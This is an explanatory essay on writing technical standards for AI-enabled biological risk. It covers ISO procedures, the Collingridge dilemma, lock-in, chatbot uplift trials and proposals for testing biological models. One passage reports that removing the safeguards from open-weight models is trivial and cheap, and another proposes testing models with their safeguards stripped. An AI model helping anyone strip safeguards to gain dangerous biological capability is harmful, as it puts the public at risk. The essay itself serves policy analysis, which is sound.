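# Setting Standards for AI and Biological Risk Before the Risk Is Understood

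## What technical standards do, and how AI could change biological risk

Biosecurity is the effort to stop people from releasing dangerous viruses, bacteria or toxins, whether by accident or on purpose. That effort now includes artificial intelligence because some AI systems can explain laboratory science to a beginner, and others can help a specialist design new biological molecules. Governments, standards bodies and AI developers have responded with technical standards, which are rules about what AI models to test, who may use them, and which synthetic DNA orders a supplier must check before filling them. They are writing these rules while experts still disagree about how large the danger is.

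Any such rule has to define what it applies to, which is difficult when nobody knows which models are dangerous. In October 2023 the US government issued an executive order on AI, since revoked, that required the developers of certain biological AI models to report their plans, their search for dangerous capabilities and their protection against theft. Biological AI models learn mainly from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. With no list of dangerous models to work from, the drafters used a quantity they could count, and applied the duty to models trained "primarily on biological sequence data" with more than 10²³ calculations. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead put the number of models above that threshold at perhaps one in the main text and at three in the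 appendix. He also noted that nobody had yet published an assessment of the risk from any tool of this kind. It was therefore uncertain how many models the rule covered, and nobody knew whether those were the dangerous ones.

Companies that make synthetic DNA need a list of sequences to block when customers order them, and somebody has to decide what goes on it.

### What counts as a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are two of the most prominent standards bodies, organisations that write standards by a formal consensus procedure. Their Guide 2, quoted in Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, defines a standard as a document that sets out "rules, guidelines, or characteristics for activities or their results", which many people can apply repeatedly. Experts must have reached consensus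 on it, a recognised body must have approved it, and it must aim to bring a reasonable degree of order to some activity. Many people use the term more widely, for any documented, repeatable rule, method or requirement for a product or process, whoever wrote it. The wider sense suits AI and biology, where governments, companies and industry groups write many of the rules.

HZN, the Croatian standards institute, prints the Guide 2 definition with a note that standards should rest on the "consolidated results of science, technology and experience". A committee writing a standard for the biological risks of AI has at best some of these results, unlike a committee writing one for screw threads.

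Standards also differ in whom they serve. Some make products work together. Two railways with different gauges cannot run each other's trains, for example, so both have reason to agree on one. Other standards, such as pollution rules, limit harm to outsiders. Roberts and Ziosi, drawing on earlier work in political science, point out that firms adopt the first kind with little prompting because compatibility opens markets to them. Firms usually adopt the second kind under pressure from regulators or customers, or to protect their reputation. Standards against biological misuse belong to the second kind, because a developer that spends money on preventing a pandemic bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to people who are neither the developer nor its customers.

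The contents of a standard can take several forms, which demand different amounts of knowledge from the people who write them.

- A terminology standard fixes what words mean. ISO and IEC have one for AI concepts in general, and a biological counterpart might settle what counts as a biological AI model.
- A test method tells everyone to measure the same thing in the same way, for instance how often a model gives correct answers to a fixed set of laboratory questions. It need not state which result is acceptable.
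- A management standard sets out what an organisation must do: assess risks, name a responsible person, keep records. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, is of this type.
- A performance requirement states a result and leaves the means open, as a rule might when it obliges a DNA supplier's software to catch a given share of dangerous test orders.
- A numerical threshold draws a line, such as the 10²³ calculations of the executive order, and attaches duties to whatever lies beyond it.

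A committee can agree on vocabulary or record-keeping even when its members have very different views of the danger. To set a performance requirement or a threshold, it needs a measure that tracks the danger and some idea of how much danger is tolerable. Much of the disagreement about when to set standards is therefore about performance requirements and thresholds, though even a definition can do harm if a later law uses it to decide whom to regulate.

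### How a voluntary document gains force

Standards bodies cannot force anyone to follow their standards, which remain voluntary until someone with power over a firm or laboratory requires them.

Legislators are the most obvious such party. They can turn a standard into an obligation by referring to it in a law, which spares them from writing the technical detail themselves. The European Union's AI Act uses a softer version. A company that follows the standards written for the Act by the European bodies CEN and CENELEC gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators start by assuming it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The company may in principle show compliance some other way, but then it has to make the case itself. Trade law adds some pressure, since the World Trade Organization encourages countries to base their technical regulations on international standards where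 these exist. However, its rules allow broad exceptions where a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate, and Roberts and Ziosi note that countries diverge in practice.

Public and private purchasers can also write a standard into a contract, and funders can make it a condition of a grant. Halstead describes a case from biology in which the White House drew up guidelines for companies that synthesise DNA. Federal research agencies were to require the scientists they fund to buy only from companies that follow the guidelines. Companies could still ignore them, but would lose those customers. Halstead saw gaps in this arrangement because it did not cover research funded by private firms or foundations.

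Finally, certification lets a firm show customers that an outside auditor has confirmed it meets a standard. It works best where a few large buyers dominate a supply chain and all ask for the same certificate. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that AI has such buyers, since customers in every sector use the same general-purpose models and no single group has much leverage.

A mistaken guideline does little harm if nobody enforces it, but it can do real damage once a statute or grant condition refers to it. The people who wrote it may not have intended that use.

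### How long ISO takes

Until 5 October 2026, an ISO committee starting a project chose a timetable of 18, 24 or 36 months from approval of the proposal to publication. The procedural rules then in force set the deadline for a complete draft at twelve months before the end of the timetable (ISO/IEC, 2024). An ISO planning chart allots those twelve months to translation, a ballot of national members, work on their comments and preparation for publication. The 18-month timetable therefore left six months for drafting.

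The three tracks no longer exist. In a letter of 1 May 2026, ISO (2026) told its committees that every project must reach the approval stage, the final vote before publication, within 36 months. Under ISO/IEC (2026), the first common rules for both organisations, their central offices automatically cancel any project that misses this limit. A committee working on an International Standard may request one extension of up to 12 months. Time that laboratories spend comparing results from a draft test method does not count towards the limit, which could matter for biology because the tests themselves are new.

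When a subject is not ready for a standard, a committee can open a preliminary work item, which is a period of study without target dates. ISO and IEC intend it partly for emerging technologies. The item now lapses after 24 months if it doesn't lead to a formal proposal. A committee that used all 24 months, then the 36 months and the extension, would have spent six years before the final vote, not counting the time needed to get the proposal accepted.

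Two kinds of document are faster to publish than a full standard. A *technical specification* is for a subject still under development, or for a draft that failed to win enough support as a full standard. It skips the long enquiry among national members and needs only one eight-week ballot. According to ISO's guide to its publications, the committee issues it for immediate use and to collect feedback. A *publicly available specification* meets an urgent need and requires a smaller majority. Both may contain requirements, and ISO and IEC allow competing specifications on the same subject as long as none conflicts with an existing International Standard.

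| Document | When a committee may use it | Vote needed to publish | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | The normal result of a full project | Two-thirds of participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | First review within five years, then up to 12 years at a time, without limit |
| Technical specification | The subject is still developing, or a full standard failed to pass | Two-thirds of participating members | As above |
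| Publicly available specification | Urgent market need | Simple majority of participating members | Six years at most, then conversion or withdrawal |

Of the three document types in the table, only the publicly available specification must eventually expire or become another type of document. The other two can continue for decades if the committee keeps confirming them. From May 2027, each committee will set a "stability date" for its documents, the end of the period in which users can expect no change, though it may revise a document earlier if it sees the need.

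### Two kinds of AI and two fears

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) introduced the distinction that most of the policy debate relies on. It separates large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, from biological design tools, which are biological AI models used to design proteins or other agents. The distinction depends on the material a model learns from and produces, so a model with a language model's architecture counts as biological if it reads and writes genetic sequences.

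Each kind raises a different concern. Language models might increase the number of people able to attempt serious harm, because they gather scattered technical knowledge, answer questions and help when an experiment fails. Sandbrink argued that several past weapons programmes had stalled because they lacked expertise that such a model might supply. He also suggested that the impression of easy access could itself tempt more people to try. He left open whether written instructions can replace practical laboratory skill. Uplift trials, which compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet, have since tried to measure this.

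The worry with biological AI models is that people who are already skilled, such as those in state programmes and well-funded groups, might become able to cause worse harm than any known pathogen could. Sandbrink describes language models as lowering the barriers to misuse and biological models as raising the ceiling of harm. Combining them might do both, if a general-purpose system learned to operate the specialised tools for someone who could not. His diagram of these effects is a sketch and is not based on measurements.

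Sandbrink and Halstead disagree about which kind of AI is the greater concern. In 2023, Sandbrink wrote that language models called for urgent action, while the risks from design tools were "less defined" and needed monitoring. About a year later, Halstead called the idea that chatbots could help novices start a pandemic controversial, and thought biological tools might pose the greater risk. But he also wrote that thousands of people could already make viruses from scratch without AI, so the importance of a given tool depends on how much it adds, and he thought most biological tools added little.

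Whoever is right about the ranking, the two kinds of AI pose very different problems for a standard. A handful of wealthy companies build the leading language models and mostly keep them on their own servers, where they can refuse requests or close accounts. Many university groups and firms in many countries build biological models, often cheaply, and most of them release the models for anyone to download and alter. Users can then remove most safeguards with little effort. A test method that suits language models may also be useless or unsafe for biological models. Testing a chatbot for dangerous knowledge usually means checking whether it repeats what experts already know. To test whether a biological model can design something new and dangerous, a laboratory might have to make it, which Halstead judged would often be too risky and too expensive. He proposed that governments begin by reviewing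 the published literature on existing models, which produces no new hazards, and that they keep even those reviews confidential.

### Two errors, and the problem of timing

A standard is too weak if a dangerous product or practice can satisfy it. The danger then remains, and the certificate or filing makes it look as if somebody has dealt with it. A standard is too stringent if its burden on harmless work outweighs the risk it removes. Standards in biology are prone to this second error because the same tools serve vaccine research and misuse, and Halstead expected that any serious attempt to prevent misuse would interfere to some extent with vaccine research.

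Tightening or loosening a standard trades one error for the other only if the standard measures the right thing. Otherwise, it can be too weak and too stringent at once. Suppose a rule covers every biological model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. A small team trains a model, at low cost, on a narrow set of data about a dangerous property of viruses. A drug company trains a far larger one on ordinary proteins to find useful enzymes. The rule exempts the first model and covers the second. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the small model would also cover a great many harmless ones, while raising it would exempt the drug company's model but still miss the small team's. The burden of being covered is slight if the rule requires only a report, but it would be considerable if the rule required safety tests or restricted release.

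This example is hypothetical, but it illustrates a doubt Halstead raised. He thought computation was a good guide to the abilities of language models, but considered it an open question whether the same was true of biological models, which vary much more.

A premature standard is one set before there is enough evidence to say what it should measure or how strict it should be. Waiting for the evidence may also fail, for a reason the British scholar David Collingridge gave in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In its early stages a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. In a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he writes that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA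 Law Review, attributes the second half of this Collingridge dilemma to vested interests, which form once people have arranged their affairs around a technology and then resist change.

Biological AI models may be a hard case of the dilemma. For most technologies, late control is expensive, as when a city has to rebuild its roads. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, controlling it may be impossible because nobody can retrieve every copy. The dilemma also applies to the standard itself. Companies build their tests around it, auditors sell certificates for it, and legislators cite it. If better evidence then shows that the standard measures the wrong thing, they all have a reason to keep it. This is called lock-in, and it means that acting early does not by itself solve Collingridge's dilemma.

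Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that later writers neglect them while constantly citing the dilemma itself. He favoured what he called corrigibility, meaning that decision-makers should keep looking for their own errors and prefer choices they can easily correct. He also advised them to keep several options open, so that no single technology becomes indispensable, and to look for arrangements that still work tolerably when a forecast turns out wrong.

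## The case for waiting until the risk is better understood

Most people who want to hold off on standards for AI and biology object to rules that would make developers test, license or restrict their AI models because someone might use them to make a weapon. Few want governments to do nothing. Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk*, a newsletter essay from early 2024, called AI "precisely the wrong layer of the production chain to target". It supported mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, export controls on synthesis machines, and identity checks for customers of cloud laboratories, which run experiments that clients order remotely. It argued that an attacker needs physical equipment, which governments can control far more easily than software.

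Supporters of waiting argue that nobody yet knows what a standard for AI models should measure, and that experts have already had to revise one warning. They add that standards committees work too slowly for AI, and that a mistaken standard is hard to remove.

### Standards without a tested threat model

A committee has to know how an AI model would contribute to an attack before it can write a useful requirement. Security researchers call a description of this a threat model. It covers who the attacker is, what the attacker lacks, and which of those gaps the AI would fill. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published evidence for the two most common threat models, which correspond to Sandbrink's two concerns. In the first, chatbots help people plan an attack. In the second, biological AI models help someone design a new toxin or a more dangerous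 pathogen. The paper assessed whether each threat model was sound and whether researchers had good ways to test it.

They found four studies of uplift from chatbots. Soice and colleagues ran one, Mouton and colleagues at the research organisation RAND ran another, and the developers OpenAI and Anthropic each reported one on their own models.

| Study | Participants | Comparison with the internet alone | Reported result |
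|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues (2023) | 9 to 12 students with no scientific training | No | Potential for uplift |
| Mouton and colleagues (2024) | 45 people with varied knowledge of biology and language models | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI (2024) | 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic (2024) | Not stated | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

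Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but they did not check how the students would have done with a search engine. When Mouton and colleagues added that comparison, the teams with a chatbot did not write significantly better attack plans. One consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four studies, and none of the four went beyond information and planning. A real attacker would also have to obtain the genetic material, turn it into a living organism, grow and test it, and release it. Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment that connected a chatbot's information to success in those later steps.

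There was even less evidence on biological models. The reviewers found no known case of misuse, and no study that followed a design from the computer to actual harm. They noted that even AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, gave drug designers less useful structures than laboratory measurement did. They also expected progress to be uneven, because biological data are expensive to produce and companies own much of them.

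The main recommendation was whole-chain risk analysis, which means studying how AI affects every step from intention to release. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a novice has a 90% chance of finding the right instructions online and a 1% chance of carrying them out in a laboratory, for an overall chance of success of 0.9%. A chatbot that supplied perfect instructions would raise the overall chance to 1%. A chatbot that added nothing to the instructions but coached the novice through the laboratory work, raising the chance of success at that step to 10%, would raise the overall chance to 9%. A standard that tested only whether a model can supply the instructions would flag the first chatbot and might pass the second.

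For this reason, Peppin and colleagues advised policymakers against mandating assessments "that lack theoretical validity or methodological rigor". EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists, later raised a similar problem with managed access, which means giving a tool only to vetted users. Its *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) says that developers without well-defined threat models cannot tell which tools need such controls or who should be allowed to use them. EBRC wanted a federal task force or a new agency to write the threat models.

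Peppin and colleagues judged that the AI systems of 2024 posed no immediate biological threat, but they considered biological harm from AI a future risk and warned that dismissing it would be "irresponsible". Their judgment of the models is now dated, and researchers have since run further trials with newer ones. Their criticisms of research methods still apply, since a trial without a comparison group remains uninformative.

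However, weak evidence of danger does not show that the models are safe. A trial with 45 participants working in teams can easily miss a moderate effect, so a finding of "no statistically significant uplift" does not rule out a moderate uplift. Some of the reviewers also worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral AI, which had a stake in how governments regulate models.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody can ethically test the whole chain, because its last steps are making and releasing a pathogen. Researchers can use harmless substitutes for some steps and must estimate the rest. People who want to wait for a tested threat model therefore need to say how much testing would be enough, and Peppin and colleagues do not. Some of what they ask for, such as clear control groups and a comparison with existing tools, could already go into a standard test method, which doesn't require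 agreement on how dangerous the models are. Their argument is therefore strong against thresholds and performance requirements but much weaker against standards for measurement.

### The alarm of 2023 and its revision

In 2023, prominent people in AI told US policymakers that language models could soon make biological weapons accessible to many more people. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for regulation of models "that could help create novel biological agents". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Congress that AI could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large-scale attack. Some experts proposed banning open-source language models, which anyone can download and alter.

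*The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, published in April 2024 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, compared these warnings with three newer findings. RAND had reported that the language models of the time did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. OpenAI had found at most a mild uplift from GPT-4, and a commission that Congress had set up to study biotechnology saw no significant increase in risk. ITIF concluded that the early proposals would have stifled innovation without dealing with the underlying biosecurity problem, and that a ban on open-source models would have been "a severe overreaction". It preferred to strengthen existing biosafety and biosecurity policies, which apply whatever technology an attacker uses.

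The strongest argument for waiting is that rules are harder to reverse than opinions, since an expert can change her mind in her next report but a legislature has to repeal a law. If Congress had passed a ban out of alarm in 2023, it would have stayed in force after the studies that seemed to justify it no longer did. A testing standard written in the same months might have copied the design used by Soice and colleagues, which had no comparison group.

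The findings of early 2024 did not refute the main warning of 2023. Amodei's warning was a forecast for the next two to three years, according to Hyperdimensional, and a study of GPT-4 could not show what later models would do. Mouton and colleagues called their results exploratory and did not rule out that later models might help an attacker.

Biosecurity experts were still worried in August 2024, when Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) reported that they wanted governments to set new guardrails for advanced models applied to biology, including those trained on genetic sequences. Their concern had partly shifted to these models from another kind of AI. A single episode cannot establish how often early alarms are false, and experts who lowered their estimates in 2024 could raise them on later evidence. But the episode does count against banning a whole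 class of technology because of a few uncontrolled studies.

### Slow committees and moving targets

Even a committee that understood today's risk might publish its standard after the technology had changed. Roberts and Ziosi investigated this problem by interviewing 50 experts, including people who write AI standards, people in competing organisations such as industry consortia, and people who use standards in companies and governments. They relied on interviews because standards bodies disclose little about who drafts a document, and no public dataset records who adopts it. Their case study was fairness in language models, the effort to stop a model from disadvantaging or stereotyping groups of people. They did not study biology, and they caution that their case does not represent every area of AI.

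The interviewees described four difficulties:

- **Adoption.** Some companies had begun to use the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, but few used the other international AI standards. Industry consortia and government AI safety institutes publish overlapping guidance, and many people felt overwhelmed by the choice. Models also change so often that a certificate may lose its value soon after an auditor issues it.
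- **Values.** Standards committees are used to settling technical questions, while fairness is partly a moral and legal one. A US rule of thumb treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it falls below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. One interviewee said it would be illegal in the UK to deploy a system built to a standard based on that rule.
- **Participation.** Civil society groups, small firms and participants from poorer countries often cannot afford the time. One interviewee thought a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Some large technology companies pay full-time specialists and place experts on several national committees, each of which has one vote. Other leading developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent.
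- **Speed and complexity.** Committees need consensus, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure fairness in free-flowing text. Even the accelerated procedures are slow compared with AI development, and their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to dominate. Efforts to include more people had slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions that others had nearly settled.

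Roberts and Ziosi reject the idea of replacing the traditional bodies altogether with newer organisations, as happened with internet standards. They argue that safety standards, unlike internet standards, depend on outside pressure, which the established bodies are better placed to supply. They recommend that bodies such as ISO write management and process standards for well-understood, "trailing-edge" problems, while AI safety institutes and industry consortia, which work faster, handle "leading-edge" matters such as the detailed methods for testing new models. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) similarly proposes that others begin the standardisation and that formal bodies continue and refine it in a second stage.

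Only some of this carries over to biology. Disagreement over values should be a smaller problem, since governments that disagree about fair hiring agree that nobody should cause a pandemic, though they may still disagree about how much risk to accept for faster research. The participation problem could well be worse, because university groups build many biological models and are unlikely to employ standards specialists. Speed is a problem for any test of a model's abilities, but less so for record-keeping or customer checks, which need not change with every new model.

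A detailed test for dangerous biological knowledge might itself help an attacker, whereas a committee can circulate a draft test for hiring bias among dozens of countries without harm. This strengthens the case for leaving biological tests to small bodies with secure procedures, although outsiders would then find it harder to check the work.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI systems, points out that a standard must either keep pace with fast-changing technology or fall back on vague phrases such as "best practices", which give users and auditors little guidance. The paper still considers credible AI standards achievable, with help from insurers.

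Opponents of waiting can reply that slowness is a reason to choose a different institution or to start sooner. If a committee needs three years and starts only when the evidence is complete, its standard will arrive three years after that. Roberts and Ziosi's advice is largely consistent with this, because they want faster bodies to work on the leading edge now. Their study supports delaying only formal international standards on unsettled technical questions.

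### The economics of lock-in

Economists have studied how societies become stuck with early choices, mostly in markets where products must work together. The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY typewriter keyboard the standard example. By his account, typists, typing schools and manufacturers each adapted to the others' choices until nobody had reason to switch, even though a better layout existed. Other economists dispute that the rival layout was better, as Greenstein (1994) notes in *Invisible Hands Versus Invisible Advisors*.

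The mechanism does not depend on the keyboard, however. Cabral and Kretschmer, in *Standards battles and public policy*, set it out using a model by the economist Brian Arthur. Buyers arrive one at a time and choose between standards A and B. Each buyer gets a benefit of 1 from the standard they personally prefer and 0 from the other, plus a benefit *w* for every earlier buyer who chose the same standard. Someone who prefers B will still choose A once

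*w* × (buyers of A − buyers of B) > 1.

If *w* is 0.05, everybody chooses A once it leads by more than 20 buyers, even if most of them would have been happier had the world settled on B.

Cabral and Kretschmer then add a policymaker who knows that one standard is better but not which one, and who can intervene only once. A policymaker who cares mainly about future users should wait until just before lock-in, because each purchase provides a little more evidence of what people prefer. One who cares mainly about present users should act at once if one standard already has a large lead. For cases in between, they suggest that it may be best not to intervene at all.

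European authorities imposed a mobile telephone standard early, and mobile phones at first spread faster there than in the United States, where regulators let several technologies compete. The early differences later faded, and the next generation of networks in both places drew on CDMA, a technology that had survived the American competition.

Collingridge's dilemma also applies to these markets. Greenstein, citing David among others, describes a short "window of opportunity" before buyers commit themselves to a supplier. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, adds that the people who make the early choices usually behave sensibly but cannot foresee what others will build on them. The makers of the first home video recorders, for instance, did not anticipate the importance of rental shops. A government can make the same mistake. The US Navy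 chose light-water reactors for its submarines, and the civilian nuclear industry then became locked in to the same design. Cabral and Kretschmer report that some researchers consider this design inferior to the alternatives.

Unlike a keyboard or telephone user, a laboratory gains little when others use the same safety test, so *w* is small and the mechanism in Arthur's model is weak. Sunk costs are a more likely cause of lock-in. Suppose a developer has spent $500,000 building the tests that a standard requires and spends $100,000 a year running them. A better standard would cost $300,000 to set up and $80,000 a year to run. A new company would prefer the better standard because it is safer and cheaper. For the developer that already complies, switching means paying $300,000 to save $20,000 a year, so it would take 15 years to recover the expense. Most of the added safety would benefit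 the public, so the developer has good reason to defend the old standard.

An established supplier may want to keep an old rule if it is expensive for newcomers. Greenstein notes that established suppliers can use standards to keep out competitors, and that committee insiders know how to work the procedures. Consensus rules also tend to favour designs based on existing technology. Uncertainty makes an old rule even harder to replace. Farrell and Saloner (1985) showed in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* that firms with identical preferences and complete information would not remain trapped in an inferior standard, but that firms with incomplete information can.

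Lock-in is probably the strongest argument for waiting, because it applies even when a committee is competent and well-intentioned. Critics can reply that a committee can limit the damage in advance. *Governing the Rule Space* (2026), a paper on governing quantum technologies, recommends expiry and review clauses, and suggests that early standards should focus on vocabulary and measurement methods. Cabral and Kretschmer's advice to wait also comes from a model in which a patient policymaker loses nothing by waiting and no disaster occurs while the policymaker gathers information.

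### The default that waiting leaves in place

While governments and standards bodies postpone decisions, each AI company decides for itself what to test and which results should delay a release. Harvard's Belfer Center describes the companies' frameworks for these decisions as useful but nonstandardised and vulnerable to competitive pressure. Researchers who publish biological models also follow their own judgement, or their institution's, when there is no common rule.

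Such defaults can also become entrenched. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) warns that corporate platforms will continue to set standards in practice if formal bodies do not speed up, and that common rules are hard to add later. The paper is mainly about standards that let AI systems work together, where lock-in is strongest. For biological models, which nobody can recall after an open release, the greater worry is that safeguards may arrive only once the danger is apparent. NTI's *Risky Business* says that may be too late.

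David also advised governments to do more than wait. He wanted them to stop the market from committing irreversibly before enough was known, and to keep options open for longer than impatient companies would like. That advice could justify delaying the open release of a risky biological AI model, an intervention that most supporters of waiting oppose.

David also explains that waiting is worthwhile when the information a government expects to gain is worth more than what it loses by leaving matters as they are. Much depends on how quickly that information arrives. In 2024, Peppin and colleagues found that researchers had barely begun to study the whole chain from an AI model to physical harm. A government that postpones a standard without paying for that research, or requiring developers to do it, may know little more when it returns to the question.

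## The case for setting standards before the evidence is complete

People who want standards now often agree with the sceptics about the state of the evidence. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biology at RAND, said in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), but she still wants governments and companies to start building safeguards. The two groups disagree about what to do while nobody knows how large the danger will become.

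*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". It is a version of Collingridge's dilemma in which AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they do not take a side.

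Some of the evidence on biological risk may never become available. There are ethical limits on testing a whole attack, and a realistic study could also break national law or the treaty that bans biological weapons. Publishing the results could help an attacker. Governments also keep much of what they know about state programmes secret. More time will not remove these obstacles, which weakens the case for waiting for conclusive evidence.

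Some AI companies have already had to decide without complete evidence. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its tests had neither shown nor ruled out that the model could give dangerous help to novices. The company added stronger safeguards anyway, and OpenAI took a similar precaution that year. Both treated the lack of proof that a model was safe as sufficient reason to act, though a sceptic would want evidence of danger first.

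### Unequal losses

A standard that is too strict delays useful research, while one that is too weak could allow a pandemic. In an October podcast from RAND (2026), Guerra said her team had planned for events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which killed a confirmed 7 million people. The influenza pandemic of 1918 was a natural disaster of that size, killing an estimated 50 to 100 million. Because such a pandemic would do so much more harm than delayed research, even a small reduction in its probability can justify considerable delays to research.

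Delayed research can also cause deaths, for instance if a vaccine arrives two years late. The argument therefore depends on a pandemic being far worse than the delay, and on the rule making a pandemic less likely.

Supporters of early action add that attempting an attack takes fewer people than it used to. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the US think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces the trend. The US bioweapons programme employed about 4,500 people during the Second World War. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons with fewer than two dozen technical members, and in 2017 two Canadian scientists recreated the extinct horsepox virus for about $100,000. These cases are not strictly comparable, because Aum Shinrikyo's biological efforts failed and the Canadians were experts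 doing medical research, but they suggest that the number of people able to attempt an attack was growing before chatbots existed.

### Releases that nobody can undo

Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Built-in safeguards offer little protection. In an interview RAND published in October 2026, Guerra said her team had found that removing them from open-weight language models was "pretty trivial and low-cost".

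Biological models are often even less protected. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools that found only 3% had any safeguard. Another study found that 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source.

Supporters of early standards have an argument that does not depend on the size of the risk. A developer who holds a model back for a year loses a year's use but can still release it afterwards, and cannot undo the release once it happens. A safety test can also affect who gets the model only if it is done before release. A government that expects to learn more therefore has reason to require the test before release, even if it has not decided what to do about a bad result.

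The argument from irreversibility has limits. Unless someone steals the weights, a company can strengthen the safeguards on a hosted chatbot or switch it off, so irreversibility gives little reason to hurry with rules for such models. It also gives no reason to hold back an open model that adds nothing to what an attacker could already do. A rule in one country also does not prevent the release of a similar model in another.

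### Safeguards that take years to build

*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, August 2026; lead author Guerra) warns that some safeguards will take years to build, test and put into use. If governments wait until the risk is undeniable, AI might be able to help an attacker long before the protections are ready.

The report proposes nine mitigations because an attacker may get past any single one. Cutting off materials and information might stop a lone individual. A state programme can usually get around such barriers, but the prospect of being caught may deter it. How much each mitigation relies on shared standards depends on how it works.

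| Aim | Mitigations | Dependence on shared standards |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools | Three, including safeguards for open-source models and managed access to sensitive systems | High, because developers need to agree which models are sensitive and who is a legitimate user |
| Restrict access to materials | One: wider screening of products and customers | High, because an attacker can go to the supplier with the weakest checks |
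| Detect misuse | Two: real-time monitoring of AI use, and sharing of warning signs | High for sharing, which needs common definitions and secure channels; lower for monitoring, which a company can begin alone |
| Deter attacks | Three: early warning, tracing an attack to its source, and rapid response to outbreaks | Lower, because a government can build much of this itself, though it gains from comparable data |

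Layers help because an attempt has to get past all of them. If four barriers each stop half of all attempts and fail independently, only one attempt in 16 gets through. But if all four rely on the same incomplete list of dangerous pathogens, an attacker who finds a gap in the list gets past all of them. A shared standard raises careless suppliers to the level of careful ones, but it can also give them all the same weakness.

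Much of this programme is uncontroversial. Even Hyperdimensional supported mandatory screening of DNA orders, as do the industry leaders mentioned in *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026). The deterrence measures don't restrict AI models. The disagreement is mostly about the three mitigations that limit access to information and AI tools, which are also the most likely to slow down scientists. Guerra's answer is to give vetted researchers access to the most sensitive tools and data, as custodians of human genome data already do, instead of banning those tools and data.

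Laboratories, screening systems and channels for sharing warnings take a long time to build, which is a good reason to start on them early. It is a weaker reason to fix a threshold early, because a committee can set one quickly once it knows what the number should be.

### What an early standard might contain

Two groups made detailed proposals in 2024, when the trials that Peppin and colleagues reviewed were still new. The first came from SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity research organisation, in response to a request for information from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In their submission, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024) cited the RAND and OpenAI trials and accepted that current models did not seem to increase biological risk significantly, but they wanted standards because the models were improving fast.

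They asked NIST to recommend several kinds of test. Multiple-choice questions would measure what a model knows, and a second AI system could score its answers to open-ended questions. Practical tasks would show whether the model could solve problems in biology, with harmless substitutes where the real task was too dangerous. Teams with different levels of skill would try to get dangerous help from the model, since novices and experts ask different questions.

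Esvelt and colleagues also warned that the choice of score can hide progress. If a test has ten steps and counts only complete success, a model that improves from two correct steps to nine still scores zero, and its next small improvement looks like a sudden leap. Partial credit would have given some warning.

They proposed testing two versions of models close to release, one with safeguards and one with them removed. If only the version without safeguards crossed a danger threshold, a standard might bar the developer from publishing the weights, because users could then remove the safeguards themselves. They also suggested identity checks for users of certain models and separate thresholds for different types of biological model. They did not say where the thresholds should lie.

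Six months later, *AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, 2024), a policy article in *Science*, called for legislation to give a US federal agency the power to evaluate certain biological models before release and to impose safety measures where necessary. Three of its ten authors had helped write the paper introducing Evo, a leading model of genetic sequences, so the call came partly from within the field.

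Their proposal covers a deliberately narrow class of models. A biological model would qualify if it was trained on a very large amount of biological data using a very large amount of computation, for example more than 10²⁶ calculations. A model trained with less computation would also qualify if it learned from especially sensitive data that are not widely accessible, such as new data linking the genes of viruses to their capacity for pandemic spread. The 10²⁶ threshold is a thousand times the executive order's threshold for biological models. Halstead counted at most three models above the executive order's threshold, so the higher one would probably have covered none in 2024.

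The second criterion is more useful because it could cover a dangerous virus model that a small team trained with little computation, provided that the team's data were not already public. A rule based on computation alone would miss such a model. Somebody would have to decide which data are sensitive, and there are proposals to do this by sorting biological data into tiers.

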